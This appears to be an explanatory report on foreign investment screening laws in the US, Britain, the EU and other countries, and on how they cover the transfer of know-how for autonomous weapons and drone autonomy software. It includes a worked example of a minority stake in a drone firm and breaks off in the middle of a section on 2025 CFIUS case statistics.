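# Foreign investment screening and control of autonomous weapons know-how

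## Investment screening and the know-how behind autonomous weapons

Investment screening is government review of foreign investments on security grounds. Officials can clear a foreign investor's purchase of a company or a stake in one, attach conditions to it, block it, or order the buyer to sell afterwards. The reviews mainly concern foreign direct investment (FDI), in which the investor gains lasting control or influence over a business. Authorities mostly do not screen passive shareholders, such as people who buy a few shares on the stock exchange for the dividends.

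Governments screen foreign investment to protect ports and power grids, citizens' data and the supply of military parts. They also screen it to control the transfer of technology, which is the reason that bears on weapons. Bromley and Brockmann point out in *Controlling technology transfers and foreign direct investment* that foreign direct investment usually transfers management, technology and organisational skills as well as capital and ownership. Economists tend to picture a foreign firm bringing its methods into the host country, while security officials worry that a foreign buyer will take the acquired firm's methods home.

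### How a review runs

The United States, for example, screens foreign investment through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury. Suppose a foreign group wants to buy an American company of sixty engineers whose software lets drones navigate by camera when the satellite signal fails. Oil firms use the software to inspect pipelines, and an army could use it to fly drones through jamming. The software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

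Buyer and seller file a notice with the committee. The law requires this for some deals. In others, the parties may choose to file because clearance normally protects them from a later order to sell. Officials then study the buyer and its ties to its home government, the company and its know-how, and the harm that could follow if the buyer got hold of them. Under the 2018 statute, they have 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation if doubts remain, with a short extension in exceptional cases. If the committee refers the deal to the President, he or she has 15 days to decide.

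Sometimes the parties to a deal do not notify the government. Officials call such a deal a non-notified transaction and have to find it themselves, from press reports, company databases or tips. A call-in is a government's decision to open a full review, whether or not anyone notified the deal.

In the simplest case, the committee clears the purchase without conditions. If it sees a risk that it thinks it can contain, it clears the purchase on conditions, known as mitigation. The buyer of the drone company might have to keep the source code on servers that only approved staff can access, accept a government-vetted security officer, or leave production where it is. Mitigation is older than the modern law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018) describes a Japanese company that bought an American maker of military ball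 bearings in 1985 after agreeing to keep production in the United States.

Government agencies must monitor a deal's conditions after it closes. They read compliance reports, visit sites and can require outside auditors, sometimes for years, and the committee can fine a company that breaks its agreement. But the company monitors its own compliance day to day, and an inspector who visits twice a year will have trouble telling whether an engineer showed a colleague from the parent firm how the software works.

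If conditions on a deal are not enough, the President can block it before it closes or unwind it afterwards by ordering the buyer to sell. To do either, the President must have "credible evidence" that the investment threatens to impair national security and must conclude that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat. Few deals get that far, partly because firms that expect a refusal tend to withdraw. *A Controlling Interest* (Pandya, 2026) argues that screening works mainly through the threat of review rather than through the reviews governments conduct. If that is right, a count of blocked deals understates the effect of screening, and nobody has a good count of the deals that investors never proposed.

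### A short history

President Ford set up CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting countries were putting their new wealth into American securities. According to a Treasury memorandum from the time, its purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment. The committee met ten times in its first five years and had no power to block investments.

In 1987 the French company Schlumberger proposed to sell Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chip maker, to Fujitsu of Japan. Although Fairchild was already foreign-owned, the Defense Department objected that the sale would give Japan control over a major supplier of chips to the military. President Reagan declined to intervene, but the companies dropped the sale under political pressure, and an American rival bought Fairchild at a discount. Congress responded in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment,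 which gave the President power to block foreign takeovers that threaten to impair national security. An early draft also covered "essential commerce", but the administration got the phrase removed because it did not want the law to permit industrial policy in general.

The first use of the new power concerned know-how. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered CATIC, a Chinese state aerospace company, to sell MAMCO Manufacturing, a Seattle firm that made metal parts for aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the worry was that CATIC might use MAMCO to obtain technology for which it would otherwise need an export licence. Export controls already required a licence to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign persons, but owning an American firm looked like a way round them.

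For two decades afterwards, presidents did not use the power, but Congress widened the reviews in 2007 after a Dubai state company tried to take over operations at six American ports. Pandya counts one deal blocked or unwound in the first thirty-six years of the American system and nine more between 2012 and mid-2025.

Chinese purchases of technology firms drove the change in Europe as much as in the United States. Annual Chinese foreign direct investment in the European Union rose by two-thirds between 2015 and 2016, to €35 billion. During this period, the appliance company Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka. Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, complained in October 2016 that China was on a "shopping tour" for strategic technology. A few months later, France, Germany and Italy asked the European Commission for new legal powers. In Washington, a Pentagon study of Chinese investment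 in American technology start-ups added to the same concern.

Bromley and Brockmann explain why artificial intelligence and robotics alarmed officials more than earlier technologies had. Defence companies were investing heavily in automation, but the information technology and transport sectors had far larger budgets. A defence ministry buys from, funds and regulates arms makers, so it has a fair idea of what they are building. It has no such ties to a start-up that works on self-driving cars, and it may not know that the start-up exists. Officials also could not easily put the start-up's products on an export control list without hurting civilian trade. Screening let them examine the buyer and the whole company at once, without first having to name the dangerous item.

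Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in 2018, and the European Union adopted a common screening framework in 2019. The European rules set minimum standards and required member states to share information about their cases, but did not require them to screen investments. Chinese FDI in the EU had by then fallen to €17 billion a year. Screening may explain part of the decline, but China also tightened limits on money leaving the country over the same period, and the effect of each can't be determined from the investment totals.

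Screening laws have spread well beyond North America and Europe. Ten of the eleven large economies that Pandya compares, including China itself, have significant screening on security grounds, and Brazil is the only exception. In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development called the shift in investment policy "historically unprecedented".

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

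States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The most widely quoted one comes from the US Defense Department's 2023 directive, which covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that a human supervises and can stop, as long as they can proceed without further input. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Many guided missiles are semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the categories depend on the human operator's role and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is.

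The test does not require artificial intelligence either. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a guide from the United Nations disarmament office, notes that a weapon can act autonomously by following preset rules, and counts mines among weapons with autonomous functions. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. A treaty might settle the boundaries, but not soon. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. A group of governmental experts is to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it will be binding.

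The definition matters less for screening than one might expect, because the same machine can fall on either side of it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American firm Anduril's Altius drone. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still decides whether it attacks, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. An army could turn it into an autonomous weapon by changing that procedure and perhaps some software. In Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025, operators selected the final targets, while software on each drone could adjust its course after the radio link failed and pick out the target by camera. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian drone, the V2U, also selects its targets without an operator.

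An official who reviews the sale of a technology company may find some part of military autonomy there, but will seldom find an autonomous weapon. Military autonomy is the wider set of functions that machines perform for armed forces without continuous human direction, such as navigation, target recognition and swarming (the coordinated movement of many drones). Companies develop much of this technology for farms, warehouses and cars.

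### What the know-how consists of

Know-how here means the knowledge needed to build and improve a system, including code, data, designs, test results and the experience of the people who made it. Bromley and Brockmann explain that export control law uses a narrower concept, "technology", which is specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Even that information can leave a country by email or in a person's head, so officials find its transfer hard to detect.

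The drone company's most obvious asset is its perception and navigation software. This consists of ordinary source code and trained models, which are files of numbers that a computer has adjusted until the program recognises a road or a vehicle. A model small enough to run on a drone fits on a memory stick, and anyone with the right password could copy the company's entire code base in an afternoon. A thief or new owner would then have a working copy of the current product. To improve it, they would also need the tools and working practices the engineers use to retrain and correct it.

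Training data are bulkier but still only files. The drone company's are thousands of hours of video, labeled to show what is in each frame. Data recorded by drones in combat are much scarcer, and they lose value if the enemy repaints its vehicles or changes its jamming, so a continuing supply from the front is worth more than one large copy.

Hardware integration know-how is harder to transfer. Drawings and parts lists can be copied as easily as code, but staff also learn from experience which faults matter and how to deal with them, such as a camera that shakes, a processor that overheats or a cheap sensor that drifts in the cold. The company's notes contain some of this knowledge but usually leave out a good deal of it.

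Engineers also learn things from testing that a rival cannot get by copying their files. A test report might record that a drone lost its way on the fourteenth flight, but the engineers also remember the three explanations they tried first and why each was wrong. Repeated military testing adds to this knowledge. The US directive, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, requires tests in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and new tests after changes to a system's operating state, including changes that come from machine learning.

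Employees can resign, move abroad or teach others. With enough time and money, a few senior engineers may be able to rebuild a product. But know-how in the harder parts of integration and testing transfers only when a team moves, or enough of it to train new members.

### How ownership moves knowledge

On the day a takeover closes, nothing technical has necessarily moved. The buyer has acquired rights, and the knowledge follows as it uses them.

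A company's directors appoint and dismiss its chief executive, and they receive papers on product plans, customers and failed trials. CFIUS treats an investor's right to appoint directors as one sign that a deal falls within its jurisdiction. Even without a board seat, an investor may have information rights, which are contract terms that entitle it to reports, accounts or site visits.

The owner can also tell the drone company to buy cameras and flight computers from a sister firm. The engineers then have to send that firm their specifications, explain their tolerances and report what broke, so the sister firm learns a good part of the design. If the owner opens a second development office in its home country and sends experienced staff to run it for two years, it even moves knowledge that files do not contain. An owner that controls the company can also have it license code and patents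 to the parent on favorable terms. Export controls may still forbid some of these steps if the knowledge is on a control list, but otherwise each of them is normal management.

An investor can have access to a company's knowledge without legally controlling the company. Control is the power to make the company's important decisions, such as who runs it, what it sells and where it operates. A venture fund with five per cent of the shares and a friendly relationship with the founders may have no control but still be able to see and learn much of what the company knows. FIRRMA extended American screening to some non-controlling stakes to cover such investors.

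A foreign buyer can also gain control of a business without gaining access to its secret work. In 1987 a French firm bought the computer division of an American multinational. The Defense Department initially objected, but the sale went ahead after the seller moved the division's classified contracts to the parent company in the United States. Some American defence contractors with foreign shareholders restrict control as well as access. Pandya, drawing on the legal scholar Andrew Verstein, describes arrangements in which the shareholders give up their votes to "proxy holders", American citizens with security clearances. As long as the arrangement holds, a foreign investor can own such a company without being able to steer it or see inside its sensitive programmes.

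### Three conditions

Screening keeps know-how from a foreign buyer only if the law covers the deal, somebody notices it in time, and the remedy stops the transfer. If the authorities order a buyer to sell a drone company two years after the takeover, the buyer gives up the shares but keeps its knowledge of the code. Even a prohibition comes too late if the buyer studied the source files during negotiations.

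Third, for a prohibition to work, the knowledge must not reach the foreign buyer by another route. Bromley and Brockmann list industrial espionage, research collaboration and joint ventures alongside acquisitions, though they regard foreign direct investment as one of the main routes. A foreign team may also solve the problem independently or find much of the answer in published research. How the three conditions apply depends on the type of know-how. Code can leak through a single carelessly run data room, so the remedy has to come very early. A working team is harder to obtain without buying the company, so a prohibition protects more in that case, although the blocked bidder can still offer jobs to individual engineers.

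## What the laws cover in the United States, Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

In most countries, whether a screening law covers a deal depends on what the target company does and how much influence the investor gets. Officials can often review deals that nobody has to report, but they may not learn about small ones, such as a young software company selling a tenth of its shares, because these rarely make the news.

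### The United States

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business, whatever the business makes. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", such as moving a research facility, dismissing senior managers or setting the company's policy on unpublished technical information. The federal regulations don't set a percentage of ownership that counts as control.

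The examples attached to the definition show that control depends heavily on the contract. A foreign fund that buys 7 per cent of the voting shares has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts. An investor with 9 per cent has control if it can veto important matters such as the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 per cent, one of seven board seats and only the standard protections for minority shareholders does not have control.

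Before 2018, CFIUS could not review a non-controlling foreign investment, even if the investor had a director on the board. FIRRMA, that year's reform, extended CFIUS jurisdiction to four more kinds of transaction, which a Treasury rulemaking notice on GovInfo summarises. The most important for know-how is the non-controlling investment that gives the investor access to information or a say in decisions. The other three are certain purchases and leases of land, changes in an existing foreign investor's rights, and arrangements designed to evade review.

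The regulations call this a "covered investment". According to FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the investor must gain access to material non-public technical information, a board or observer seat (or the right to nominate someone to the board), or involvement, other than by voting its shares, in substantive decisions about matters such as critical technologies. There is no minimum stake, and one official example is a 4 per cent holding with the right to observe board meetings.

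Foreign investors often put money into an American fund as limited partners, who supply capital but don't manage the fund. According to eCFR, a limited partner who sits on the fund's advisory board has not made a covered investment if the partner receives no technical information and has no say in the portfolio company. The investment may be covered if the fund gives the partner the company's unpublished technical information.

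The American rules described so far track knowledge closely, but a covered investment must be in what the regulations call a TID US business, short for technology, infrastructure and data. Such a business works with critical technologies, runs certain critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data on Americans. A drone software company that qualifies will normally do so through its work with critical technologies.

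eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* defines these almost entirely by reference to export control lists. They include everything on the US Munitions List, certain nuclear items, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under a 2018 export law. For dual-use goods and software, the relevant list is the Commerce Control List. An item on it counts only if Washington controls it for particular reasons, namely under multilateral regimes (for national security or missile technology, for instance), for regional stability, or because it is useful for secret listening. Many items are on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which restrict sales to a handful of countries. Those items are not critical technologies.

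The filing duty also depends on the export rules. In the first two years after FIRRMA, parties had to file if the target made critical technology for use in one of a set of listed industries. The Treasury replaced that test in 2020, as Kelley Drye's *New Export Control Test for CFIUS Mandatory Critical Technology Filings* explains. Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties must now file at least thirty days before closing if the company would need a licence to export its critical technology to the investor. The test also applies to the investor's larger shareholders. If exports to the buyer's country need no licence but exports to the country of its 25 per cent owner do, the parties must still file. A separate filing rule applies to some investors with government owners.

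This design means the committee does not have to define artificial intelligence or autonomy, but it has the same gaps as the lists. An export list describes goods by measurable properties such as range, accuracy or wavelength. A program that recognises a vehicle in a video frame has few such properties, and may be nearly the same on a harvester and an attack drone. In a takeover, officials can still examine the whole company without such a description. Congress extended the committee's reach to minority stakes, but only where the item is already on a list.

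The Commerce list makes fine distinctions between types of navigation software. Base's *Classification Details*, a third-party copy of the list, has an entry for source code that improves certain hybrid navigation systems to a stated accuracy by continuously combining heading data with, for example, satellite positions. The United States controls that code for national security reasons, among others, but it controls the navigation and avionics software in another entry for anti-terrorism reasons only. Two start-ups with similar products could therefore have different legal positions because one program is more accurate.

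The United States loosened its export controls on commercial drones twice in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, let companies export without a licence less sensitive commercial drones that can fly for less than an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export control group. A broader rule in August removed national security controls from most drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for less than three hours, according to the law firm WSGR. The earlier threshold was one hour, or thirty minutes for drones that could fly steadily in strong gusts. The rule made the same change for software and technical knowledge tied to these drones, which the United States now controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

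The law firms' summaries of the August export rule do not discuss CFIUS, but under the rule much of the software for short-endurance drones no longer seems to meet the definition of critical technologies. A company that makes only such software would then no longer be a TID US business on technology grounds, and a foreign investor could take a minority stake and a board seat without coming under CFIUS jurisdiction. This is open to some argument, because the definition covers items controlled "pursuant to multilateral regimes" and the Wassenaar list also has an entry for drones. On the ordinary reading, though, an item that the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons doesn't meet the definition.

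Several kinds of drone stay under the stricter controls. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* lists those with at least three hours' endurance, those with a range of at least 300 kilometres, and those that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation instruments. Drones designed for military use also face tighter rules. The Bureau told exporters to check a drone against the military category if, for a military customer, they had added even one minor feature that a civilian version would not have. A company's first army order can therefore bring it under the stricter controls. Until then, the law may treat it as an ordinary software business, even though its engineers already have most of the know-how the army wants.

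In the United States, CFIUS can review a deal that gives a foreign buyer control of a company whose software is not on any relevant list, but the parties have no duty to file on technology grounds. If the foreign investor buys only a non-controlling stake in such a company, CFIUS usually cannot review the deal.

### Britain

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) took effect in January 2022. It applies to British as well as foreign buyers and has no minimum deal value, as Katten's *UK National Security and Investment Act* notes. Buyers must notify the government and wait for approval if the target carries on a listed activity in one of 17 sensitive sectors and their shares or votes in it rise above 25 or 50 per cent or reach 75 per cent. They must also do so if they gain enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution. Any such purchase completed without approval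 is void.

The sectors range from civil nuclear power to transport, and 2021 regulations describe the activities in each. Four of these descriptions are relevant to autonomous weapons.

The artificial intelligence schedule covers technology that lets a device or program perceive its environment through data, interpret the data using processing designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. Because that definition would cover much of the software industry, the schedule applies only to companies that research AI, or develop or produce something that uses it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. Object recognition for drones falls directly under the first purpose, whether or not the software is on an export list.

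In substance, the advanced robotics schedule covers machines that can sense their surroundings and carry out physical tasks with some autonomy, along with their core components. A maker of self-navigating drones would probably be covered. A company that sells only software would have to determine whether the software counts as a component, unless it recognises objects, in which case the AI schedule already covers it.

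The defence schedule covers companies that research, develop or produce goods or services for defence or national security and that either are government contractors or subcontractors or hold classified material. It does not cover a start-up with no defence work, even if its product would be useful to an army. The military and dual-use schedule, like American law, refers to export control lists. It covers companies that research, develop or produce the listed goods and technology, and some that hold the information needed to make them.

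British law names the relevant technology more directly than American law does, but it sets a much higher threshold for the size of stake that must be notified. An investor with 24 per cent of a drone company and a seat on its board has no duty to notify, though the director it appoints may read every technical paper the board receives.

Ministers can still call in a smaller deal if the investor gains "material influence" over the company's policy, a test the NSI Act takes from merger law. The competition authority has seldom found material influence with a stake of less than 15 per cent, but it can do so where the investor also has a board seat or other leverage. Ministers generally have six months to act after they learn of a deal, and no more than five years after it closes. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer broke a duty to notify.

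The call-in power also covers assets, including "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as source code, algorithms, designs and trade secrets. A buyer gains control of an asset under the Act by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before, so a licence can be enough. Ministers can therefore review a transfer of code even if nobody buys a share. Few screening laws cover know-how so directly. But nobody is required to notify ministers of a licence or an asset sale, so they may have to find out about it some other way.

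The government began to revise the 17 descriptions in July 2025. Its consultation drew 41 responses, 25 of them on artificial intelligence. The first draft no longer covered companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, but it added companies that create or improve AI capabilities or increase the speed of computation. Some respondents complained that the draft still covered routine business. Others asked for a threshold based on computing power. Such a threshold would suit large language models but could easily miss drone software, which has to run on a small chip and often takes little computing power to train.

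The UK government published its decision in March 2026 in a response document, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Ministers say they will refocus the main AI condition on companies that "create or modify the AI systems themselves". They will exclude routine business use, the use of licensed third-party systems, and certain modifications and tests that companies carry out when they deploy AI in the normal course of business. They also plan to narrow the part on AI testing to work that directly bears on national security. The listed changes do not include a computing threshold.

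A company that writes its own object-recognition software creates AI systems, so it will probably stay within the narrower definition. A drone operator that licenses the software would probably fall outside it. Excluding the operator seems reasonable where the concern is know-how, although a foreign developer might want the video if the operator has thousands of hours of its own.

The consultation proposed no changes to the robotics, defence or dual-use descriptions, but it did propose new sectors for water, critical minerals and semiconductors, the last of which would absorb computing hardware. The government estimates that the whole package could lead to between 10 fewer and about 35 more notifications a year (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Ministers promised to put the changes to Parliament later in 2026. Some of the promised clarity will come through guidance rather than changes to the legal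 wording. Irwin Mitchell's *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms* calls this disappointing. Guidance helps a company decide whether to file, but a court would apply the regulations.

### The European Union

Regulation 2026/1386 replaces the EU's 2019 framework and requires all 27 member states to screen foreign investments. Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation* notes that 26 member states already had screening laws and that Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026, so this requirement changes little in practice. The more important change is a common list of sectors in which every member state must require authorisation before a deal closes.

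Parliament and the Council had agreed the text by May, and Parliament's position matches the final act (European Parliament, 2026). The EU published the regulation on 26 June 2026. Some institutional and preparatory provisions have applied since 16 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *New EU Regulation on the screening of foreign investments* (2026). The rest applies from 17 January 2028, and member states must update their own laws by then, according to Paul Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*. Until then, national rules determine which deals need approval.

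The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on the screening of foreign investments in the Union* (2026) sets out a common list that includes companies that develop, produce or sell military goods or technology on the EU's defence list, or items on its dual-use export control list. The common list also covers semiconductors, quantum technologies, certain raw materials, election systems, and some infrastructure and financial institutions. The preamble justifies the military and dual-use entries by the risk of transferring control over "defence-related capabilities, technologies and know-how".

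The entry for artificial intelligence is narrower than its title suggests. It covers companies that research or develop either of two things:

- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications;
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systems based on them.

The terms "general-purpose model" and "systemic risk" come from the EU's AI Act of 2024. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The grammar of the first entry leaves it slightly unclear whether the words about space and defence apply to the models or only to the systems built on them. They probably apply to both, since otherwise the entry would cover every general-purpose model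 and the second entry would add little.

Most drone software that recognises vehicles is a specialised model trained for that task, so it falls outside both entries. A company that adapts a large vision-and-language model to let a drone follow spoken orders would come much closer to being covered. The definition fits the systems that dominated European debates on AI, but much military autonomy relies on smaller ones.

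The regulation does include "drones and vehicles (air, land, surface and underwater)" in a list of technologies that officials must consider when they assess risk, along with AI-enabled systems and advanced guidance and navigation. A company that works on a listed technology does not have to file for that reason alone. The Commission can update the list by delegated act, and it has similar powers over the lists of EU programmes and critical medicines, but adding drones to the mandatory sectors would apparently require new legislation. The first evaluation of the regulation, due about four and a half years after entry into force, must cover whether the mandatory sectors should change.

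Screening may still cover an autonomy company if its technology is on the EU's dual-use list. That list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement and has used the endurance thresholds that the United States abandoned in August 2026. Software written specially for a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight for two hours can therefore be a listed item in Europe but fall outside critical technologies in America, which can affect whether an investor has to file.

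The regulation sets no minimum percentage for a stake. It applies if the investor gains "effective participation in the management or control" of the company. An investor that can determine the company's commercial policy has such participation. One that can materially affect that policy through shares, votes, contracts or "significant board representation" may also have it. The regulation leaves open whether one director out of seven is significant. Member states may set their own voting thresholds, so two countries could treat the same investment differently after 2028. The regulation does not cover purely financial holdings, where the investor has no intention to influence management.

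The 2019 framework covered only investments made directly from outside the Union, so a foreign group could avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Luxembourg, and some national laws did not cover such purchases either. The new regulation covers purchases by any EU company that a foreign investor directly or indirectly controls, but not by one in which foreigners hold shares without control. Facilities that foreign investors build from scratch (greenfield investments) need no authorisation under the EU minimum, though member states may require it, as A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* points out. A foreign group that opens its own laboratory and hires local drone engineers may therefore face no screening in some member states.

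Each national government still makes its own decisions. Other governments can send comments and the Commission can issue opinions. The host government must give them "due consideration" and explain any disagreement, but it may still approve the deal. Some deals must go to the other governments automatically, including those by government-controlled investors in the mandatory sectors. If a deal needs no prior authorisation but falls within a national screening law, officials must be able to open a case on their own initiative for at least 15 months after closing. The period is at least 24 months if the parties failed to make a required filing.

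According to the preamble, many risks arise as soon as the investor gains influence, and in the mandatory sectors a completed deal could bring "irreversible access to sensitive information". This reason for reviewing deals before they close fits know-how well. Officials who find a deal only through the 15-month power cannot prevent such access.

### Italy, Germany and Estonia

The new regulation sets a common minimum but leaves in place national laws that go beyond it. These laws differ most in how large a stake triggers a filing.

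Italy has one of the lowest notification thresholds. Its golden power, which dates from 2012, lets the government veto or set conditions on transactions that affect strategic companies and assets. In defence and national security, buyers from any country must notify the government, starting at 3 per cent if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Outside defence, a 2020 decree covers artificial intelligence, robotics and other critical technologies. Under it, a buyer from outside the EU must notify if it acquires at least 10 per cent of the votes or capital and the investment is worth at least €1 million, and again as its holding passes 15, 20, 25 and 50 per cent. The golden power also covers some decisions by the company itself, such as transferring strategic assets or moving its head office abroad, so the government can examine a transfer of technology even if the shareholders stay the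 same.

Germany's foreign trade ordinance names drone autonomy more precisely than any other law discussed here. It covers developers and manufacturers of unmanned aircraft with equipment for automated or autonomous navigation, and of the essential components or software for those functions. A buyer from outside the EU must notify the economics ministry when acquiring at least 20 per cent of the votes in such a company. If the company makes items on the military part of the export list, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and applies to all foreign buyers, including those from the EU. The ordinance has a separate entry for artificial intelligence, but it concerns programs usable for cyberattacks, disinformation or surveillance of people.

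The German ministry can also review a stake below the thresholds if extra board seats, vetoes over strategic decisions or special rights to information give the investor influence comparable to that of a holder at the threshold. The parties don't have to notify the ministry of such a deal, so it must find the deal itself.

Estonia, which has a small but active military robotics industry, had no general screening law until September 2023, although its export controls already applied to military goods. Investors from outside the EU now need a permit to acquire 10 per cent or more of a company in a listed sensitive field, including parts of the defence supply chain.

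### Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and China

Canada can review almost any foreign investment on national security grounds, including minority stakes, whatever its size. For years, however, investors could often notify the government after closing, and those who bought minority stakes did not have to notify it at all. A 2024 amendment provides for filing before closing in sensitive sectors, to be specified by regulation. Its test for minority stakes is close to the American one, based on access to unpublished technical information and rights over the board.

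Japan's thresholds are much lower. Foreign investors must notify the government before they buy 1 per cent of a listed company in a designated sector, and even a single share of an unlisted one may require notice. The sectors include weapons, aircraft, space and many dual-use goods. Investors can often avoid the filing if they promise to take no board seat and seek no access to secret technology.

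In Australia, foreign investors need approval to acquire a direct interest, usually 10 per cent, in a "national security business", whatever the price. A smaller stake can count as a direct interest if it brings influence over management. National security businesses include companies that develop critical technology intended for military use, so a drone software firm with only civilian customers may not qualify. The Treasurer can review many other deals for up to ten years afterwards.

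Israel is a large exporter of military drones but has no general law for screening foreign investment. An advisory committee set up in 2019 examines foreign investments that regulators refer to it in sectors such as finance and communications, but it does not cover most technology start-ups. Separate laws let the defence ministry restrict foreign ownership of designated defence companies and license their exports.

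Since January 2021, China's current security review measures have required foreign investors to report any investment in the arms industry or fields that support it, however small the stake. In key technologies and important information technology, they must report investments that give them actual control, which includes a strong influence over decisions on personnel or technology. By law, the government's decision is final.

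### A 12 per cent stake in a drone software firm

The laws can be compared by applying them to a hypothetical firm based in each jurisdiction in turn. The firm has 40 employees and sells farms and pipeline operators software that steers drones and recognises objects in their video. An army could also use the software, but the firm has no defence contract and holds no classified material. A private foreign investor offers €3 million for 12 per cent of the shares and one of seven board seats, with only the standard protections for a minority shareholder. The investor has no government owners and comes from a non-EU country that gets no special treatment under US screening rules.

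In the official US example, a 13 per cent stake and one of seven board seats do not give the investor control. The board seat would make the deal a covered investment only if the firm is a TID US business. If the software works mainly on short-endurance drones and is on no stricter list, the firm is probably not one, and CFIUS would then have no jurisdiction. If the US government controls the export of any of the software for national security reasons, CFIUS has jurisdiction, and the parties must file if the firm would need a licence to export that software to the investor. The outcome therefore depends on the software's export classification, which the firm may have decided itself without any official check.

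In Britain, the firm falls within the AI schedule because it develops software that identifies objects. But a 12 per cent stake is less than half the size that triggers a mandatory notification. Ministers could still call the deal in if the investor gained material influence, which would take more than the votes attached to a 12 per cent stake. A board seat might be enough, especially if the director had relevant expertise and the other shares were spread among many holders.

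In Italy, a 12 per cent stake bought for €3 million exceeds both the 10 per cent threshold and the €1 million minimum. The parties must therefore notify the government if the firm's technology counts as strategic under the 2020 decree, and AI and robotics software may well count. If the investor had valued the whole firm at less than about €8.3 million, the same stake would have cost less than €1 million and the parties would not have had to notify. Early-stage companies are often worth less than that, even though their founders may already have written the most important code.

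Germany's ordinance describes the firm's product almost exactly, but the threshold is 20 per cent. Since the investor would hold only 12 per cent of the shares, the ministry could review the deal only if the board seat and other rights gave the investor influence comparable to a 20 per cent holding. That would be hard to show, because one seat in seven is about 14 per cent of the board, close to the investor's shareholding.

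Under the EU rules that apply from January 2028, the firm is outside the mandatory sectors if its software is neither on the dual-use list nor based on a general-purpose model. If any of the software is on the list, the firm is in a mandatory sector, and the parties need authorisation if a 12 per cent stake and a board seat amount to effective participation. National law may be clearer, and it may also cover a firm that the EU minimum leaves out.

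| Rules | Does the firm's field qualify? | Is the stake large enough? | Must the parties file? | Can officials review the deal anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, software on no relevant list | No | No, only control would count | No | No |
| United States, software under national security export controls | Yes | Yes, because of the board seat | Yes, if export to the investor needs a licence | Yes |
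| Britain | Yes, as AI that identifies objects | No, the threshold is above 25% | No | Only with material influence |
| Italy | Probably, as AI or robotics | Yes, above 10% and €1 million | Probably | Yes, if the technology is strategic |
| Germany | Yes, as software for autonomous drone navigation | No, the threshold is 20% | No | Only with influence comparable to 20% |
| EU minimum from 2028, software not on the dual-use list | No, unless based on a qualifying general-purpose model | Depends on effective participation | No | If national law covers the deal |
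| EU minimum from 2028, software on the dual-use list | Yes | Depends on effective participation | Yes, if there is effective participation | Yes, if there is effective participation |

When an investor takes a small stake and a board seat, only Italy is likely to require a filing whether or not the software is on an export control list. British and German law cover the technology, but their filing requirements depend on the investor's share of the votes, even though a director sees much the same papers whether the investor holds 5 per cent of the shares or 24. American law can require a filing because of a board seat, but only if the technology is on an export control list.

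Suppose the investor raises its holding to 26 per cent after its director has attended two years of board meetings. Britain and Germany now both require a filing before it buys the extra shares, and either government can block the purchase. In the United States, the software is still on no relevant list, so whether the government can review the purchase depends on whether the larger holding and its rights amount to control.

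## What the official case statistics show

The United States, Britain and the European Union each publish an annual report on investment screening, with counts of the deals that officials reviewed, approved with conditions or blocked. Blocked deals make up about 1 per cent of cases or less in all three. It is hard to tell from these counts how much know-how screening has protected, partly because none of the reports has a category for military autonomy.

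### The United States

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, according to its annual report to Congress. The total had fallen from 440 in 2022 to 325 in 2024. Parties submitted 207 of the 2025 filings as full notices and 140 as declarations, a shorter form that the committee must answer within 30 days. CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations and asked for a full notice in 36 cases.

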